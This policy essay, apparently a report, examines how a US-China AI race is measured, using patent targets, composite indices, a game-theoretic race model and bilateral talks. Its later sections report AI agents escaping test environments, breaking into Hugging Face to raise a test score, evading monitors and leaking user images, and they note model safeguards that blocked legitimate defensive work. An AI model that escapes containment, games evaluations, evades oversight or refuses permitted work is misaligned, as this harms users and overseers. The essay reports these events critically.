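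The simplest way a measure fails once it becomes a target is gaming, where people improve the number without improving what it stands for. The 2023 chip controls, for example, limited how much arithmetic a chip could do but not the speed of its memory, so Nvidia designed the H20 with little arithmetic power and very fast memory. The senators tried to prevent a repeat by covering chips with fast memory and by setting a much lower limit for designs that first go on sale after January 1, 2026.

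The capacity test also has a gap. If a Chinese company installed H200s in a data center it owned in Malaysia, the exporter would need a license, but the chips would not add to the capacity installed in China. The department could truthfully certify that the sale left the American advantage in national capacity unchanged, so the test would not stop the sale. The sale could still be blocked, because the department would also have to certify that it was safe for national security.

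A target in gigawatts would be easy to game at home too. A gigawatt of ten-year-old chips counts the same as a gigawatt of new ones, so a company could keep obsolete equipment running to hold its total up. The easiest way to game lead time is to change the release date. A company that gives the public limited access to an unfinished model a month early adds a month to the measured lead without speeding up any research. Developers could also tune their models to whichever tests the government used.

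People can also make a measure misleading without trying to fool anyone, by neglecting what it leaves out. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts and an employer can measure only some of them, rewarding the measurable parts draws effort away from the rest. Their model implies that a weaker reward, or none, can sometimes work better. An agency with a gigawatt target would favor building giant new sites over putting idle chips to use. An agency defending a 12-month lead would focus on the best American model and give little attention to cheap ones, even though cheap Chinese models are winning customers like Airbnb.

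Goodhart's original point was that a correlation can weaken once policy relies on it, even if everyone is honest and attentive. American data center capacity has been a fair guide to useful compute partly because companies build where they expect customers. Suppose they have built 50 gigawatts and 80% of it is in use. The government then subsidizes another 10 gigawatts to reach a target, mostly at sites that companies had judged not worth building. If customers use only 30% of the new capacity, total capacity rises by 20% but the amount in use rises by 7.5%.

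The lead in models could lose its meaning in a similar way. A long lead used to suggest that American researchers had found methods their Chinese counterparts hadn't. If Washington lengthens the lead by restricting chips and distillation, Chinese researchers may be as skilled as before and could catch up quickly once they get around the restrictions.

### China's patent targets

China made patents a target in 2011, when its government aimed for 3.3 invention patents per 10,000 people by 2015. The country reached 6.3, then set a target of 12 by 2020 and reached 15.8. Local governments helped raise the numbers by paying companies and universities to file. Some applicants split one invention into several applications or filed for ideas with no commercial use. In 2020 China's patent office received about 1.5 million applications, two and a half times as many as the US patent office.

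Chinese officials knew that the patent count had become a poor measure. In January 2021 the patent office told local governments to end their subsidies for patent applications by mid-year. The five-year plan adopted that March replaced the old target with one for "high-value" patents, such as those in strategic industries or those kept in force for more than ten years. China had 6.3 of these per 10,000 people in 2020, and about 60% of its patents didn't qualify.

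China's patent targets produced some of what the government wanted, along with a great deal of waste. China had as many high-value patents per person in 2020 as it had patents of every kind in 2015. It is very unlikely that nearly all the 2015 patents were high-value, so the number of high-value patents very likely grew a lot too. But anyone who compared countries by counting patents greatly overestimated China.

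### Combining the measures into one score

A composite index is one response to the weakness of any single measure. Researchers score each country on several factors, weight the scores and add them up. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) used seven factors and put the United States ahead, 68.1 to 59.4. The investment bank Morgan Stanley reportedly used nine factors and put China ahead, 73 to 72. If the nine factors carry equal weight, ten more points on any one of them would put the United States ahead.

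| Factor in Li and Yin's index | Maximum | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Industry and economy | 20 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Technical performance | 15 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| Education and talent | 15 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| AI for science | 10 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Policy and governance | 10 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Social impact | 10 | 4.1 | 7.0 |

China leads in only one of the index's factors, social impact, which covers how widely people use and accept AI. China would lead overall if that factor's weight rose from 10% to more than about 31%, with the other weights shrinking in proportion. That is a large change, so the American lead in this index is fairly robust to disagreement about how much adoption should count. But someone who agrees with Jeffrey Ding that the spread of a technology matters most might still choose a weight that high.

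The scores within each factor need as much scrutiny as the weights. About 40% of the American lead comes from policy and governance, where Li and Yin credit the United States partly for rapid growth in federal and state action on AI legislation. The Trump administration regards many of those state laws as an obstacle to winning the race. If it struck them down, the United States could lose points in the index for a policy meant to help it beat China. Li and Yin also use patent data. They cite China's 69.7% share of the world's AI patents in 2023 but don't discuss the targets and subsidies behind Chinese filings.

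Weights matter even more when each country is far ahead on something. Suppose an index has only two factors, models and electric power. The United States scores 90 on models and 50 on power, while China scores 75 and 90. If w is the weight on models, the United States leads when:

90w + 50(1 − w) > 75w + 90(1 − w)

This simplifies to 15w > 40(1 − w), so w must be more than 40/55, or about 73%.

| Weight on models | United States | China | Leader |
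|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 82.5 | China |
| 60% | 74 | 81 | China |
| 75% | 80 | 78.8 | United States |
| 90% | 86 | 76.5 | United States |

Neither country changes between the rows. The choice of scale has a similar effect. If researchers converted electricity into points differently, they might give the United States 70 for power instead of 50. The United States would then need a weight of only about 57% on models to come out ahead.

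Leaving a factor out of an index gives it a weight of zero. Rhodium Group's index covers eight layers, from raw materials to applications, and uses market shares to score each from 0 to 4. Rhodium argues that the usual focus on chips, cloud computing and models "disproportionately flatters areas of US strength". Its index also scores the United States together with its allies, so it does not measure how the United States alone compares with China.

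Another problem with an average is that it lets one strength make up for any weakness. China's surplus of electricity, for example, would raise its score on such an index even though its developers are short of chips.

A composite index can't settle the argument over H200 sales. If it included both chip sales and relative compute, whether a sale raised or lowered the score would depend on how many points of market share the index's designer thought a given loss of compute was worth. Huang and Banks would choose different weights for the same reasons they disagree about the sale, though building an index would at least require them to state those weights.

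### In defense of imperfect targets

The realistic alternative to a target is usually a vague aim, not the perfect judgment that critics often compare targets with. Nobody can prove that the government has missed a vague aim. But if the White House had promised a 12-month lead, this year's much lower estimates would embarrass it, and Congress could ask what had gone wrong.

Targets can also get agencies to concentrate on a neglected problem. In the early 2000s the British government set maximum waiting times for hospitals in England, published the results and threatened the jobs of managers who missed the targets. Economists who compared England with Scotland, where managers faced less pressure, found that waits fell more in England, with little sign that hospitals had neglected other care to achieve this. Some hospitals and ambulance services manipulated their figures, however. The English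 targets also measured something patients cared about directly, unlike a target for gigawatts, which hardly anyone wants for their own sake.

A government that wanted a target for AI could limit the damage by pairing each number with another that gets worse when people game the first. It could pair a gigawatt target with the share of that capacity in use, and the lead in months with the gap in points on tests that developers haven't seen. Adding these numbers makes gaming harder but loses some of the simplicity that made a single target attractive.

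It would also help if the people responsible for the result didn't measure it. The Commerce Department approves chip sales to China, promotes American AI exports and houses the center that estimates the lead in models. Under the April version of the OVERWATCH Act, it would also certify that its own approvals didn't harm the American advantage in compute. That version does allow the director of national intelligence to submit a separate assessment of how a sale affects American leadership in AI.

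## Whether a race objective makes AI more dangerous

Even a perfectly accurate measure of the American lead could do harm if developers skipped safety tests to increase that lead. Critics of a race objective expect developers in both countries to skip tests. Supporters expect the opposite, because a country that is comfortably ahead has time to test its models properly. The best-known mathematical model of an AI race partly supports both views.

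### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The race works like this:

1. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
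4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 2, a skilled team can be so far ahead that a weak one can't catch up even by dropping every precaution, but if µ is 0.5, a team that does so can beat any careful team.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

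The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety level by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

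s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With e at 1 and µ at 2, two teams would choose complete safety, while five would each choose a safety level of 0.4, making the chance of disaster 60%.

The paper also gives formulas for races in which teams know more. These are the chances of disaster for some illustrative values:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
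|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. There, only weak teams take risks, and they are less likely to win against many rivals. Reducing enmity between teams always makes the race less dangerous.

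A relative objective probably raises e. A government that has promised to beat China has to count a Chinese success as its own failure, even if the Chinese AI works well and harms nobody. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Taken literally, that puts e close to 1. An absolute objective, such as a certain amount of data center capacity by 2030, needn't affect e.

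The objective also treats each country as one team, but several American companies are racing against each other and China. In the model, merging teams usually makes the race safer, but telling every American company to go faster leaves the number of teams the same.

### Publishing the score

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is always safest when nobody knows how anyone is doing. A government scoreboard comparing American and Chinese positions would move the race toward the last column of the table.

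When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to set its own safety below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). It won't try to overtake if s × (1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which is true when s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is bigger than e.

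Suppose two teams compete with e at 1 and µ at 2, and the leader's capability is 1.8. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9. If a scoreboard then shows the rival at 1.7, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1, but if it shows the rival at 0.5, the leader takes every precaution.

So a scoreboard makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. It usually raises the average danger across all possible gaps, though it can lower it when skill and enmity both matter little, as in the table's last row. Most estimates in 2026 put the American lead in models at three to nine months, but nobody knows whether that is a large or small Δ.

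A real scoreboard would probably add only modestly to what developers know, since they can already see test scores for their rivals' models within days of a release, unless the government included unreleased models. The political effect could be bigger, because a president embarrassed by a shrinking number might press companies to release models sooner, which would make losing worse for them.

The paper acknowledges that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement requires. Two countries can't check a promise to slow down if neither knows roughly what the other has.

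The model simplifies by assuming that all teams are equally hostile to each other and that whatever they know about capabilities is exact. Only the winner's precautions matter in the model, but in 2026 a developer in fifth place can also release an AI system that helps hackers. The model also assumes that safety work always slows a team down. In practice, some safety work improves the product, since few customers want an agent that ignores its instructions. The model explains how a race can push careful people into taking risks, but its percentages aren't forecasts.

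### Spending a lead on safety

The rule that safety equals Δ/e is also the best theoretical argument for wanting a lead. A developer nine months ahead can spend three months on testing and still be six months ahead, while a developer one month ahead would lose its lead by doing the same. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a related argument in November, saying that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

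This works only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead. The clearest test came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He called on developers to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Trump refused, saying "We're leading China in AI" and "frankly I want to keep it that way."

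The lead was his reason for continuing at full speed. That is consistent with a policy of keeping as large a lead as possible, because any month spent on testing shrinks the lead. A government can spare months for testing only if it wants a large enough lead rather than the largest possible one.

The administration has been willing to accept delays of several weeks. In June 2026 it cut off Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for about two weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Trump's executive order that month included a voluntary government assessment that can take up to 30 days. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) presents the order as a change of course. Thirty days is a third of a three-month lead or a ninth of a nine-month one, but the lead actually lost is smaller, since a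 developer can train its next model while officials test the last one.

Companies have slowed down as well. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts open models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Altman told the UN Security Council in September that the company had slowed down before and would do it again. The pause is good evidence that competition doesn't rule one out. But it came after a break-in, and the argument for a lead is that it allows precautions before such an incident happens.

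David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies that if their unreleased models were frightening, they could slow down without anyone's permission. But the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, though all would be safer if all slowed down. A lead over China doesn't solve this, because a company six months ahead of the best Chinese developer could be only weeks ahead of its nearest American rival, and would lose customers to that rival if it stopped. Sacks's advice leaves each company to slow down on its own, whereas the people who signed the July letter on pacing AI research, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted the government to help build the tools for a joint slowdown, according to Fortune (2026).

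A leader considering a pause also has to know how long its lead is. A six-month pause would leave a country with a nine-month lead three months ahead, but it would put a country with a three-month lead three months behind. Published estimates in 2026 cover that range, and they leave out unreleased models.

Finally, the leader has to keep its models from being stolen. Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January and tests it until June, while software companies use it to find and fix flaws in their products. If Chinese hackers copy the model in February, they can skip the tests and have four months to exploit any flaws that haven't been fixed. The White House's science office accuses Beijing of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to steal American AI, as the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI doomers are doing Beijing’s work* (2026) notes. If the accusation is right, developers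 need much better security before a long pause makes sense. A race encourages this precaution, because a company that wants to win has its own reasons to guard its models.

### China as a reason for and against safety measures

Since 2025 American officials and lobbyists have repeatedly cited China as a reason to reject limits on AI. When Trump cancelled Biden's order on reporting safety tests, Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements in 2025 about protecting the country's competitive edge, and its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. In September 2026 a Treasury official said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios).

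The *Washington Examiner* article uses the argument against a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would indefinitely freeze new data centers above 20 megawatts. "A moratorium does not pause AI. It pauses American AI," writes Nathan Leamer, who heads the advocacy group Build American AI. He is right that a freeze in one country wouldn't stop the others. He also says, much less convincingly, that China would gladly absorb every megawatt that Americans don't build. China already has more than enough power for every AI chip it can make or import, and export controls would keep it from buying most of the chips that American sites no longer needed. The new data centers would more likely go to Norway or Malaysia.

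People have also used China to argue for safety measures. The House chairmen who investigated Airbnb want companies to list the AI models inside their products, mainly so that buyers can find the Chinese ones. In June, the government used export control law to stop the release of Anthropic's models, because the United States has no safety law specific to AI. Garekar calls the episode proof that the White House has a "kill switch".

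These measures mostly keep American AI away from adversaries or protect Americans from foreign AI. The measures that officials reject because of China would slow American developers or make them answer to regulators. If the pattern holds, a race objective would direct attention to Chinese hackers and spies and away from accidents with American models. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were American. Hugging Face's chief executive told the Security Council that his team tried to use closed American models for its defense, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model (Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

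### Who promoted the race

Technology companies have used the race with China in their lobbying since at least 2017. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the history:

- In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".
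- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on areas like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.
- In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. It said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."
- In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI already had a $249 million Pentagon deal, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War".
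- In its comments on Trump's Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

The evidence that companies promoted the idea is strong, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong. Transformer accepts that some of its advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. China did publish a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI, and its best models are only months behind.

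Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip sales, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to allow them. Both have money at stake, so that alone doesn't show which is right. Transformer also has an interest, since its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, concentrates on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic. The same funder supported two of the research groups that Transformer thinks helped convince the Biden administration that there was a race to AGI.

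Opponents of a slowdown made the same kind of argument about Amodei. Sacks said Amodei's proposal looked like "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. Trump called it a hoax, saying no industry's leaders would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. The two objections assume opposite effects on the companies, and in either case Amodei's motives aren't evidence of whether swarms of agents could take over the internet.

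A company's interest is a good reason to check its factual claims, and some can be checked, such as Altman's claim that China had a Manhattan Project for AGI. Nine years later, the Chinese government still hasn't pooled the country's compute, a step Transformer calls necessary for any serious state effort to reach AGI.

### Whether the race could become real

Transformer's larger worry is that the race narrative will be self-fulfilling. If Washington keeps insisting that whoever gets to AGI first will dominate the world, Beijing has a reason to race for it even if it never planned to. Chinese supporters of precautions would also have a harder time making their case, since their opponents could say that the Americans won't slow down either.

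There is a little direct evidence. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. One Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but that person was in a position to know.

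The strongest form of the prophecy hasn't come true. American officials and companies have talked about a race for about nine years, and China still puts most of its effort into spreading AI through the economy. Beijing has clearly responded in chips, with an all-out effort to make its own, but that was a reaction to export controls. Washington's treatment of Chinese companies probably matters more to Beijing than its stated objective. Still, a declared objective would make some of those policies harder to reverse, because a president who relaxed them could see the official lead fall.

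### Talks between the two governments

The race hasn't prevented the two governments from talking about AI. Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at their summit in Beijing in May 2026, and in July officials were planning the first AI talks of Trump's presidency (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026)). The first session was in September, and Chinese officials described it as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The United States proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

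On September 24, the day he met Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). Two days later, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs from the summit, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

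Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. That is broader than the agreement Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent said AI shouldn't act on its own in "major military actions", but AsiaOne's report doesn't define "major" or describe how either side could check that the other is complying.

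Alerts, shared testing methods and human control of weapons slow developers little or not at all, which may be why both governments could accept them while competing. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The race objective therefore seems to have limited the talks to measures that would not slow AI development.

A joint slowdown would need much more. Anthropic says several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to take part. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this proposal as an extremely complex process of AI arms control. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a cruder agreement, in which the United States and China would limit how many gigawatts of data centers they add. Satellites could check much of this.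 By one estimate, the United States has 56 gigawatts and China has 24. If each added only 10, the United States would still lead by 32 gigawatts, but the ratio of its capacity to China's would fall from 2.3 to 1.9, so Washington could see the deal as keeping its lead or as losing part of it. Both countries could also get around the limit by putting better chips in existing data centers.

Supporters of a lead say it would help the United States get good terms in such a negotiation. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, so the American advantage in chips gives Washington something to offer. Washington instead tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China still agreed to the military statement. That suggests pressure doesn't stop Beijing from making agreements, at least those that require little of it. Analysts told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile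 truce* (2026) that the new controls would test the limits of the détente. But however long its lead is, the United States can't trade it for Chinese restraint if it won't give any of it up.

Chinese state media and commentators, by contrast, said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times (2026)). China has also been building its own coalition. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology.

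The talks might help with measurement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, according to former US officials, the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. In the model, knowing more about a close rival makes the race more dangerous, but without that knowledge neither government could tell whether the other was keeping an agreement.

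Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in Caixin, thinks the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. A binding agreement on those requirements would be the first between the two governments that could slow down their own companies.

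## What comparisons with China leave out

Two countries could each have 56 gigawatts of data centers and models six months ahead of China's, yet differ in ways those figures don't measure. In the first, foreign spies can't copy the best models, developers report accidents and fix the causes, and data center companies pay for the power lines they need. Wages rise as AI makes workers more productive, and towns have agreed to host the data centers. In the second, hackers have already copied the best models and developers hide accidents. Households pay for the new power lines, most of the gains from AI go to the shareholders of a few companies, and the state overrules towns that object to data centers.

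The two countries score the same on both measures in the proposed objective, yet hardly anyone would say their AI policies were going equally well. The United States could therefore lead China on every measure while its own policy went badly, though the example doesn't show that this is happening.

The two countries might not stay level, because some of the second country's failures would eventually shorten its lead. China would catch up faster with stolen models, and towns that felt cheated might block further building. By then it would be too late to prevent the harm, and a shrinking lead wouldn't reveal the cause. Other failures might never affect the lead. A country can stay ahead for decades while its police misuse AI or its households subsidize its data centers. Working out which country the United States resembles requires other indicators, most of which are less reliable than a count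 of gigawatts.

### Misbehaving and stolen models

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, models had escaped test environments, hijacked websites and tried to get around the systems that monitor them. As far as anyone knew, most incidents had caused no real harm, but OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts this as its second pause since July.

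The figure of tens of thousands is hard to interpret because it combines real incidents with tests that companies designed to provoke misbehavior, and successful attempts with failed ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of a task that the model couldn't complete any other way. Companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs. At a rate of 1.5%, 500,000 runs of such a task would produce 7,500 attempts, and a company that doubled its testing would double its count without any change in the model.

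Counts of public reports depend on who notices and complains. The Loss of Control Observatory, which Britain's AI Security Institute funds, relies on posts on X. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). The AI Incident Database, which draws heavily on news reports, shows much slower growth. It logged 101 incidents from August through October 2025 (Atherton, 2025), or about 34 a month. By September 2026 its numbering had gone from 1253 to 1697 (AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*), which works out to between 40 and 45 incidents a month.

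One count almost doubled in a month, and the other rose by about a quarter in a year. Both could be right, because the first covers only AI systems that disregard their users' wishes, while the second also includes deepfake scams and chatbots that harm teenagers. Atherton told TIME that the rise in his database partly reflects closer media attention, and that reporting captures only a fraction of the harm. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks incidents through news coverage, found that incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news.

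Comparing such counts with China's would be worse still, because a country would look safer if its companies disclosed less. In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and plans for a disclosure framework (Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). A Chinese developer's incidents would not be counted if it did not disclose them. The scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus asked his readers to imagine the reaction if Chinese AI had behaved as OpenAI's did (Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*). He has a point, since an American model that breaks into an American company does not reduce the American lead. Mandatory reporting would give better figures, but TIME notes that existing rules in California and the European Union cover only the most serious cases.

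A developer also has to prevent theft of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, since anyone who copies them has the model. In 2024 the think tank RAND proposed a usable indicator, a scale of five security levels, the highest of which is meant to stop the most capable governments. But no one regularly publishes an independently checked figure for the level each developer has reached. In 2025 Anthropic said its new protections weren't meant to stop government programs that targeted the company specifically. A machine-written summary on the OECD site describes models from OpenAI and Anthropic as exposed to theft by China-linked hackers, but this is weak evidence. Developers have a fair reason to say little, because a detailed security rating would help attackers. The government could inspect developers privately and publish only whether each one had passed.

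### Jobs, incomes and electricity bills

The White House expects economic benefits from leading in AI, but the size of the lead doesn't show who receives them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, cites a 2023 study in which customer support agents with generative AI tools became 14% more productive on average. Their employer could have used that gain to raise pay, cut prices, increase profits or employ fewer agents, and the American lead over China would have been the same in each case.

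One indicator of how a country divides such gains is labor's share, the part of business output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. But the share had been falling since about 2000, long before companies used generative AI, so the record low is weak evidence of AI's effect. The measure is still useful to watch because if AI made the economy grow quickly and labor's share kept falling, workers would be getting a smaller part of the new wealth, though not necessarily less money.

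Evidence on jobs is easier to connect to AI but harder to generalize. Stanford economists who studied payroll records in 2025 found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic could explain some of the drop, because both affected software companies. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab studied the whole labor market that autumn and found no clear disruption, but a problem confined to people starting their careers would hardly show in national totals. James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter Faster, Please!, argued in August 2026 that the predicted collapse of white-collar work still had not happened.

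Of the things these comparisons leave out, electricity costs are the most closely tied to data center capacity, because building data centers adds to both. Data centers could use up to 9% of American electricity by 2030, according to an industry estimate that GAO cites. The clearest evidence on prices comes from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants in advance for being available when demand is high. The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $333 for the year starting in June 2027. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about 40% of the cost of the auction for the later year, or $6.5 billion, to data centers.

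That cost is only one part of a household's bill, and PJM isn't typical of the country. Old power lines, storms and the price of natural gas also raise bills. A large new customer can lower them by sharing the fixed costs of the grid, and researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that prices rose less from 2019 to 2024 in states where demand grew more. Whether households pay for data centers depends largely on the rates that state regulators set, so two states could add the same number of gigawatts with very different results for their residents.

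Many Americans don't want data centers nearby. A Heatmap headline that Faster, Please! reprinted in August put opposition to local data centers at 75%. People who tell a pollster they oppose a data center may never act on that view, so canceled projects are a useful check. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion worth of projects in the second quarter of 2025, though developers often announce projects they might not have built anyway. Pethokoukis compares the backlash to the one against nuclear power. He thinks it will make construction slower and more expensive but won't stop it as long as investors expect good returns.

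### Trust, liberties and concentrated power

In the best-known figures, 72% of people in China trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Klaassen and McDonald explain the difference partly by experience. Digital payments, health care and public services improved many Chinese people's lives within a generation, while many Americans associate the same years with stagnant wages and gig work. They also cite UN Development Programme polling in which trust is highest in low-income countries and lowest in the richest ones. If trust follows recent economic experience this closely, it is a poor measure of how well a government manages AI.

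Trust can also be misplaced. The second imaginary country might score higher on trust, because people who never hear about accidents have less reason to worry. In China, survey respondents may also be reluctant to criticize something their government promotes. A better sign of consent would be whether people who object have any way to change the outcome, such as a vote on a data center or an appeal against an automated decision. Hardly anyone collects data on this, and many of these procedures don't exist in China.

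Comparisons with China can also give false reassurance about civil liberties. Freedom House, an American group that rates countries' political rights, gave the United States 73 out of 100 for internet freedom in 2025, three points lower than the year before, and gave China 9. The United States could lose 60 points and still be ahead. The ratings also depend on experts' judgments and cover much more than AI. Incident databases add some detail. Entry 1697 in the AI Incident Database concerns a former California police officer who reportedly used a network of license-plate cameras to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. That case became public because he broke the law and someone caught him, so an incident database would contain nothing about a police department that legally used the same cameras to follow protesters.

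Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute. That share counts as a strength in a comparison with China, but it also worries people who fear that a few executives could decide who gets AI and on what terms. Ownership alone doesn't settle how much power the companies have, since they compete with each other and rent much of their compute to others. But a government that judged itself only by its lead over China would have little reason to object if those five companies became two.

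### Government competence and resistance to misuse

Governing AI well takes officials who understand it. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that AI companies are drawing away the professors and students whose expertise society needs to oversee those companies. According to Stanford's AI Index, about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022 and 20% into universities, which leaves less than a tenth for government and everything else, though these figures are old. Governments also need people with other expertise, and Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, include lawyers, auditors and specialists in fields such as medicine.

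Prabhakar and colleagues also offer a way to compare governments. They score a country's official AI policies on whether they address serious risks, protect people affected by AI decisions, and give some institution the means to carry out the policies. A country gets no extra points for having more compute, a bigger economy or more AI workers, though these are what people usually count when they compare the United States with China. The weakness is that the scores cover only written policy, so a government could write excellent rules, never enforce them, and still score well.

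Spending is a rougher measure of the imbalance. The $10 million that Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology to evaluate Chinese models comes to $1 for every $67,000 that the largest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year. Testing costs far less than building, so the two amounts needn't be close. But a small team will struggle to keep up with several companies each releasing a new frontier model every few months. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, told The New York Times that "there are no adults in this room," a remark Parekh quotes in an article on governments' slow response.

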